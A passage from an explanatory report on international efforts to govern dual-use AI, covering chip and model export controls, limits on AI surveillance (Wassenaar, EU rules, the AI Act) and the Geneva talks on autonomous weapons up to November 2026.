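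The American rules mainly restrict chips and the means of making them, whereas the Chinese draft also covers AI models. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The banned items include AI that generates and alters malicious code, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) also lists among the banned items the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as national defence. Models with at least 2 trillion weights, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence.

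The ban on defence agents defines military use by what a developer designed the product for. This works for purpose-built systems, but not for general models that an army can redirect with an instruction. The size limit would cover some general models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, but many smaller ones would fall below it.

The exemptions are wide. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson who said that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, and companies that want to release restricted technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically.

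These exemptions still let foreign armies download and adapt the weights that Chinese companies publish, as the Chinese military researchers did with Llama. China has commercial reasons to accept this, since its companies have gained users abroad with cheap and capable models. The ministry said the controls were for security and did not target any particular country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted by Chan, saw them partly as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies.

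The US government has also tried to limit access to particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction.

### Smuggling and effect

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Outsiders know little about the total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in the previous year.

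Legal gaps may have mattered as much as smuggling. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Diffusion Rule was not enforced. US agencies also disagreed about enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules.

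The effect of export controls on Chinese AI is difficult to measure. Gomes cites data from 2025 that put about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The controls were meant to produce this gap, but American companies had also spent far more on data centres, so the figures don't show how much the controls contributed. According to AsiaOne, the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese rivals find ways to narrow their lead.

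The case most often cited against the controls is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model, R1, in January 2025. Gomes takes it as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. That conclusion is fair, but DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so its success also shows how much a loophole in that rule helped. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips troubled the company more than a lack of money.

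Chinese commentators expect the controls to backfire. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who accuse American officials of stretching the idea of national security and who predict a faster shift to Chinese chips. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but a company that cannot rely on American suppliers does have good reason to buy from a domestic one, even if its chips are slower.

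Little public evidence shows whether the controls have achieved one of their main purposes, weakening China's armed forces. Adapting an open-weight model takes so little compute that an army could do it with chips bought before 2022. The controls are more likely to limit the training of new frontier models, which would affect the army later and indirectly. They also differ from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, under which most buyers can qualify for reactors and fuel by accepting IAEA inspection. No international body inspects data centres, so a Chinese company has no comparable way to show that its computing is peaceful.

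## 2013 to 2026: attempts to limit AI surveillance

Chip controls are meant mainly to hold back foreign armies, but a government can also use AI against its own people. The same face recognition software that can pick a dissident out of a crowd also unlocks phones and helps find missing children, and few people would want to give up those uses.

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. Developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. For two lists a and b, the software typically computes

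s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

and reports a match if s is above a chosen threshold. A phone makes one comparison, with its owner's stored face, which engineers call verification. A police system may compare every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, which they call identification. Both can run on the same model. The uses differ in who is on the list, where the camera points and what happens after a match, and an inspector could not learn any of that from the model's weights.

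The length of the watchlist also affects how many innocent people the police stop. Suppose the software wrongly reports a match once in a million comparisons, and the cameras in a city centre capture 100,000 faces a day. A search for one missing child would produce a false alert about every ten days. A list of 1,000 people would produce 100 false alerts a day. If ten people on the list walked past that day and the software recognised nine of them, 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8 per cent, would be correct.

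Agreements to limit surveillance also lack the reciprocity that helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that gave up the bomb under that treaty could expect its neighbours to do the same. A government that stops tracking its own dissidents does little for its neighbours' security, so they have little reason to offer anything in return. It would also be taking a tool away from police it controls.

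### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments first tried to limit AI surveillance through export controls, which could restrain foreign police forces without restraining their own. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting countries, 41 at the time, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member licenses exports under its own laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) notes that the arrangement targets no particular country and that no member can veto another's sales.

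Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts how the Arab uprisings of 2011 exposed repressive governments' use of Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had given the Libyan government, and campaigners pressed Britain to restrict exports of surveillance tools. In December 2013, after British and French proposals, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two export controls.

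One concerned "intrusion software". *Cyber surveillance* (2018), by the American law firm Covington, quotes the definition: software that is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts data or changes how a program runs. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or command this software, but not the software itself, because that might have stopped researchers from sharing samples of it.

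The other control covered systems that monitor traffic on a national internet backbone. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that these systems extract and index the traffic, search it for particular people and map who is in contact with whom. The control does not cover social networks or commercial search engines.

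Security researchers objected to the rule on intrusion software because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A tester hired to probe a bank's defences may write code that evades detection and takes over a program, which is close to the rule's definition of intrusion software. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, and it drew heavy criticism. *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* gives one of the critics' examples, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product but the export rules prevent the researcher from acting on it immediately.

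In joint comments that July, EFF (2015), an American digital rights organisation, and other human rights groups set out evidence of abuse and supported the purpose of the controls, but asked for a narrower rule that would not restrict security research and testing.

The United States then tried to renegotiate the text, which required all 41 members to agree. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the members accepted only minor changes in wording at their December 2016 meeting. A year later they exempted the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyberattacks. The United States adopted the control in 2021, eight years after agreeing to it.

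The original definition was based on what the software does, and the exemptions corrected it by also taking into account why someone is sending it. Licensing also protects nobody if the licensing government approves of the sale. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but has similar controls, licensed exports of Pegasus, phone spyware that several governments used against journalists and activists. Neither of the 2013 controls covered face recognition.

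### The American listing of 2019

On 9 October 2019 the US government instead named particular users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations to a list of foreign buyers that can receive American goods only under licence. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019), twenty were government bodies: Xinjiang's public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and one other institute. Xinjiang is the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

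The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which makes voice-recognition software. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* quotes the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, who said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

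By naming users, officials avoid having to define surveillance technology. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the licence requirement applied to any hardware, software or technology subject to American export rules, wherever the sale took place, and officials would probably refuse licence applications. But the listing controlled only what these companies could buy. Hikvision could still sell cameras to the police in Xinjiang or to a foreign government, as long as it could make them without the restricted American parts.

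### The EU's catch-all rule

The European Union's 2021 export regulation lets authorities require licences for cyber-surveillance products that are not on any control list. The Council of the European Union describes these as dual-use products specially designed to watch people secretly, using data from computer or communications networks. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted product if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who already knows that the buyer intends such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

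The guidelines that the Council approved in October 2024 interpret these terms. Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, but it need not have been the only one. Exporters must know of the intended misuse, not just of a theoretical risk, but they may not avoid that knowledge by failing to investigate. Warning signs include advertising that promotes a product for covert surveillance and a buyer with close ties to a government that has a record of repression.

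Face recognition qualifies only in some cases, such as software for analysing stored video, and only if its makers designed it specially for covert surveillance. Cameras for filming public spaces do not qualify, although a complete system that combines them with AI might. A developer who sells the same face-recognition software to airports, banks and police forces can plausibly deny that covert surveillance was its main purpose. Visible cameras are not obviously covert, but under the guidelines public surveillance can count as covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about.

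### Purchases, unrest and exports

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether governments buy face recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. The four economists searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, matched them to 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. They compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats recorded in news reports between 2014 and 2020, by prefecture (an administrative area below a province) and by quarter.

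Prefectures with more unrest bought more AI in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases then rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Since prosperous or fast-changing areas might have both more unrest and more AI purchases, the economists also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. When the economists counted only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, on days with unrest elsewhere in China, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

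To test whether the purchases worked, they examined how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, their basic estimate is

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI).

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock (zero on this scale) and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, produced such a reduction. The EU's export rule leaves out the cameras that made the software more effective.

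The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

The evidence that unrest leads to AI purchases is stronger than the evidence that AI suppresses unrest. The basic estimate of how much AI suppresses unrest is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although some other versions are statistically stronger. The weather varies at random, but prefectures did not acquire AI at random, and those that bought more may have differed in ways the economists could not measure. The contracts also don't show how police used what they bought. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

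In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied exports of the technology. They used a Carnegie Endowment report, company websites and news reports to collect 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. The economists compared these with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some countries trading more with each other in general.

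On that comparison, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The United States showed no such tendency. Autocracies and weak democracies were also about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. They did not buy more American surveillance AI in such years, and mature democracies did not buy more from China in response to unrest.

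Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each to buy surveillance AI, against 8.5 for the other countries, so buying it is not in itself a sign of repression. Among autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined in those that bought more from China during unrest, but the economists think both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's effort to tighten control. A similar, less certain decline accompanied purchases from the United States.

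Only 1 of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. This is one of the most striking comparisons but also one of the weakest, because if imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

The data on deals come largely from public announcements, so they would miss any secret sales. American companies may not have announced sales to autocracies, so the economists repeated their comparisons without the United States and found similar results. They knew the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals. The data end in 2021, before language models that can search and summarise intercepted messages became widespread.

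### The EU AI Act and live identification

Export rules leave a government free to use surveillance technology at home. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some of those uses directly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people remotely, in real time, in places open to the public, with three exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from an American policy group, stresses that all the elements of this definition must be present for the ban to apply. The same model can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its use:

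| Use of face recognition | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A phone checks its owner's face | Allowed, because this is verification |
| Police search live video for a kidnapped child | Allowed if national law provides for it and an independent authority approves |
| Police scan a protest for known activists | Banned, unless a listed exception applies |
| Police search a recording of the protest later | Outside the ban, but subject to rules for high-risk systems |
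| A shop looks for suspected thieves on its own behalf | Outside the ban, but subject to rules for high-risk systems |

The exceptions cover targeted searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; specific and imminent threats to life or genuine threats of terrorism; and suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Except in terrorism cases, police may look only for particular individuals. They must also limit the time, the place and the groups of people affected. These limits keep the watchlist short, which reduces both false alerts and intrusion.

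A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Before using a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

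Police may use live identification only if their member state passes a law choosing which of the Act's exceptions to allow. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, notes that a state may ban live police identification completely. The Act does not apply to national security and military uses. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from the European criminal law journal eucrim, reports that the Commission wants these exclusions read narrowly.

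In July 2026 an amending regulation delayed many of the Act's other duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas where the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal guide to the changes, confirms that the ban on live identification stayed in force. For now, the Act therefore restricts scanning a protest live far more than searching the recording the next day, although data protection law applies to both.

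Italy has tested the limits of the exceptions. In July 2026, as parliament considered a decree on live facial recognition, a Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want public monitoring of people's daily movements and called this "a clear ban". Government sources answered that Italy would continue to respect the Act, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). On 4 August, Cinelli's *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had backed the decree after opposition members walked out. The committee wanted the "competent magistrate" to authorise real-time use. In Italy that term can mean a judge or a prosecutor, and a prosecutor leading an investigation is a weaker check on the police than a judge.

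McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October. Several other European governments are also interested in the technology, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance. Even though the EU has a common court and independent regulators, the strength of the ban depends heavily on how each government writes its exceptions.

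### What an international body would need

An international body would have to define surveillance by its use and legal safeguards. The Wassenaar dispute showed that a technical definition can also restrict defensive security work. The EU's export guidelines show that a definition based on design can miss general-purpose software. A workable rule could cover any system a state uses to identify or track people without their participation. It would specify whom police may look for, who must approve the search, and how long they may keep the results.

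Governments would claim national security exemptions, as they did in the AI Act. A surveillance agreement could partly address this by borrowing from IAEA practice, under which a state that withdraws uranium from safeguards for a submarine must still tell the agency how much it has withdrawn. The agreement could require each government to declare how many systems it has exempted and which court or minister approved them, without revealing the targets. But inspectors would have no physical inventory to expose a false count of software, as they do with uranium, whose mass they can check against earlier records.

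The agency would also need a register of purchases and deployments. The Chinese contract data show how much such records can reveal, even when a government published them for other reasons. If sellers and buyers both had to report each deal, the agency could compare their reports, much as the IAEA matches shipments of nuclear material with receipts. The register would still miss software that a government wrote itself or downloaded for free. It should also include cameras and large servers, which are harder to conceal.

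A register shows that a police force has a system but not whom it looks for. For that, auditors would need logs recording the time of each search, the operator, the legal approval, the database and the result. To make later changes detectable, the system could give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a function that gives a completely different output if anyone alters its input. If the police sent the latest fingerprint to the agency every day, they could not rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch.

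A government could still withhold the log, and the agency would have to report the refusal, as the IAEA does when it cannot enter a site. It could also run a second system that keeps no log. The fingerprints would help show that the declared records were correct, but not that they were complete. Iraq exploited the same weakness in nuclear safeguards before 1991. Auditors could look for missing searches by comparing the log with court approvals, arrest files and network traffic from the cameras, but would probably miss a small secret system.

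Auditors might also see private information about the people the police had searched for. They would not need to see much of it. If a share q of searches lacked proper approval, the chance that a random sample of n entries would include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one search in every hundred is improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search, even if the log contains millions of entries. Police could replace names with codes, and auditors could read the sample on police premises and take away only totals. IAEA inspectors accept similar limits when they visit plants with trade secrets. But auditors would need to know the person's identity for some entries, because otherwise they could not tell whether a "terrorism suspect" was a journalist.

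IAEA practice is a poor guide to judging whether surveillance is justified. Its inspectors can report that plutonium is missing without deciding why, whereas a surveillance auditor would have to decide whether a court had good reason to approve a search. The IAEA reports on states' nuclear material, not on how they treat their citizens. Surveillance also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, since a single search can lead to a dissident's arrest.

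Human rights treaties offer closer models. Under a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, international experts visit prisons and police stations, speak privately with detainees and report confidentially to the government. More than 90 states have joined, but China, Russia and the United States have not. The governments that accept such visits may be those least likely to need them, a problem nuclear safeguards share.

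An AI agency would have to give people affected by surveillance a way to complain, which the IAEA has never had to do. These people may not know that police have searched for them, and complaining could put them in danger. The agency would have to accept complaints from lawyers and rights groups on their behalf, and check the logs without revealing who had complained. The European Court of Human Rights offers a precedent in a 2015 case against Russia, where it allowed a journalist to challenge a system of secret phone interception without proving that anyone had listened to his calls.

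Export licensing would give the agency's findings some force. EU exporters must already consider what UN and European bodies have reported about a buyer's country, and an adverse audit would make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. Suppliers could also sell advanced systems only to police forces that accept audits, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires buyers of reactors to accept safeguards. This condition would give some governments a practical reason to join the agency.

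Such a condition would achieve little without China. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the main exporters of reactors were all members. China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries between 2008 and 2021, and a government could turn to a Chinese company if another supplier refused it. Chinese exporters have some commercial reason to accept audits, because about half of their deals were with mature democracies, where buyers may want evidence of how a system works and who can see its data. The Chinese government has much less reason to let auditors see how its police, who are among the industry's most important customers, use the technology.

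## 2013 to 2026: attempts to limit autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much of its technology is civilian, and its camera, processor and recognition software may be the same as those in a drone that inspects power lines. Governments have discussed limits since 2013, mainly in Geneva among members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. By December 2026 they had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on the need for human control, but not on any new binding rules.

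### Where autonomy begins

Autonomy is a matter of degree. A pilot who flies an armed drone by remote control steers it, searches for targets, picks one and fires. Designers can hand these tasks to software one at a time. On some drones in Ukraine, the operator picks a vehicle on a screen and the software steers the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. A person still chooses what to hit. If an update lets the drone look for another vehicle when it loses the first, it can attack a target that nobody chose, even though the drone itself looks the same.

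Some older weapons attack without a human decision about each target. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Few governments want to give up ship defences like Phalanx, but an exception to a ban for "defensive" weapons could also cover an automatic gun that guards a border against people on foot.

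Even after an attack, outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon operated autonomously, because the wreckage of a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be identical. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish whether they had done so.

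Software can also help direct an attack without controlling a weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts checked each target. Such a program falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike, even if the approval is a formality. The same is true of Project Maven, the American system for analysing drone video.

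### From discussion to a draft

In April 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Any CCW member can take part, and the group decides by consensus.

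In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. One principle addresses dual use by stating that no measure should hamper progress in peaceful autonomous technology or access to it. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

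In 2023 the group received a more concrete mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). Under the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, the group worked through successive versions of a "rolling text" (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

The General Assembly, which votes by majority, put pressure on the group. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had supported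 the 2023 resolution. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and these could not change the CCW's consensus rule.

### What the draft would ban and regulate

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those steps. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, as with the Harpy, or if it only destroys objects. Because the description covers what a weapon can do, a drone with an autonomous mode would qualify even if its operator never switched the mode on. The text leaves room to exclude some types later, so governments could exempt ship defences.

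The draft takes a two-tier approach, banning some systems and regulating the rest. It bans the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law for other reasons. It also bans using a system when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. These bans add little, since existing law already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it. They would mainly help by making governments check whether each system can comply.

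The rules for permitted systems are more specific, though most of them use "should" instead of "must". They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A simple calculation shows why those limits matter. If civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at a rate r per hour, and the software mistakes a share p of them for targets, the expected number of mistakes is

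r × area × hours × p.

Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre and a weapon's software mistakes one in a hundred for a target. If the weapon searches 20 square kilometres for three hours, it will encounter 120 civilian vehicles and can be expected to attack about one. If it searches 5 square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter five, and the expected number of mistaken attacks falls to 0.05. The commander has reduced the expected harm by limiting the area and duration of the search, even though the software's error rate is the same.

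The experts adopted their final report in early September 2026, after delegations weakened the draft in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the changes to states including Russia and the United States. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, records what other delegations thought was missing.

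| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| A system that changes its own mission limits | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
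| Legal review after a system is modified | States should review significant changes | Absent, according to France |

The last two omissions matter most for software. A legal review assesses a weapon as it was on the day of the review, but a later update can change how the weapon recognises targets without leaving any physical trace.

The report kept the description of autonomous weapons and the need for human control, and the American delegation praised both. But governments interpreted the agreed wording differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

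### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law

Campaigners want a treaty that bans some weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and for strict limits on the rest. It addressed the elements of a binding treaty in a working paper, ICRC (2026), before the experts' last session. In comments on the draft report that August, the ICRC called the description of these weapons essential and urged governments not to narrow it.

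The moral argument for a ban is that a machine cannot understand what killing someone means, so leaving the decision to it denies the victim's dignity. This objection would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A practical argument is that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for those mistakes. If a drone attacks an ambulance it has misidentified, the commander may have expected it to work, the programmer may never have foreseen the situation, and a court may find that neither intended the attack.

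Austria told the September meeting that another mandate only for talks would settle nothing, and wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Switzerland also sought a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and political commitments. China has distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons since 2022. It counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other conditions, nobody can stop it once it is running. An army would have little reason to buy such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would place almost no limits on China.

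Russia maintains that existing law is enough. Its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. He accepted the need for human control but said each state should decide what form that control should take. The United States prefers voluntary norms and exchanges of national practice. India does not want a framework to impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

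Nobody in these talks disputes that humanitarian law applies. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Supporters of a treaty argue that these rules assume a person judges each attack, but that someone who launches a weapon that will choose its target two hours later can judge only a category of attacks. Russia and the United States can answer that commanders who lay mines or fire at distant coordinates already work with incomplete knowledge and are still legally responsible.

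That answer is reasonable for a weapon confined to a small area and a narrow type of target. It weakens as the area, the time and the range of targets grow, and existing law does not specify where the limit lies. If every state chooses its own form of human control, outsiders also have no common standard for judging violations.

Autonomous weapons could protect civilians in some cases. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and a guided drone may do less damage than artillery. These advantages depend on the software working in smoke, in crowds and against deliberate deception. American Patriot missile batteries had people at the controls when they shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

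### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027. The Peruvian committee chair, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

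The consensus rule let a few governments overrule them. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents and says Russian objections over procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his sequence of events is consistent with the news agencies' reports.

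On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the change of verb in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

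Under the resulting mandate, the experts will draw up an international instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only at the end whether to make it binding. Thöni expects the work to identify which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with restrictions. The mandate goes further than another agreement to talk because the group must now produce a text, but any member can still block it.

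Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had warned that negotiations might not start in time to meet that goal. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had set no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

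Some supporters now want to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines after the CCW had failed to. South Africa and South Korea argued in September against splitting the talks between forums. A separate treaty could be stricter and stigmatise the weapons, but Russia, the United States and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave it because they feared invasion, which suggests that countries are more likely to abandon such a ban when their armies strongly want the weapon.

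### The American directive and the REAIM summits

The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting.

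Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before full development and again before the armed forces use it. They check that commanders can limit when and where it operates, that it has passed realistic tests, and that it will stop or prompt an operator for input if it cannot stay within its limits. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive, although Congress requires it to report changes.

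The directive shows that an army can operate under the kind of controls the Geneva draft describes. It also shows the limits of self-regulation, because the department that wants the weapon also interprets the standard, reviews the weapon and grants the waiver.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a wider voluntary effort in February 2023 with the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

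REAIM covers far more than weapons, including intelligence analysis and decision support, and it does not need consensus. But its texts create no legal duties or inspections. Support fell as the texts became more specific, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have not endorsed the latest one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no treaty in place, the American company Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. It had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including on classified networks, and sought assurances that the armed forces would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put similar wording into AI contracts generally.

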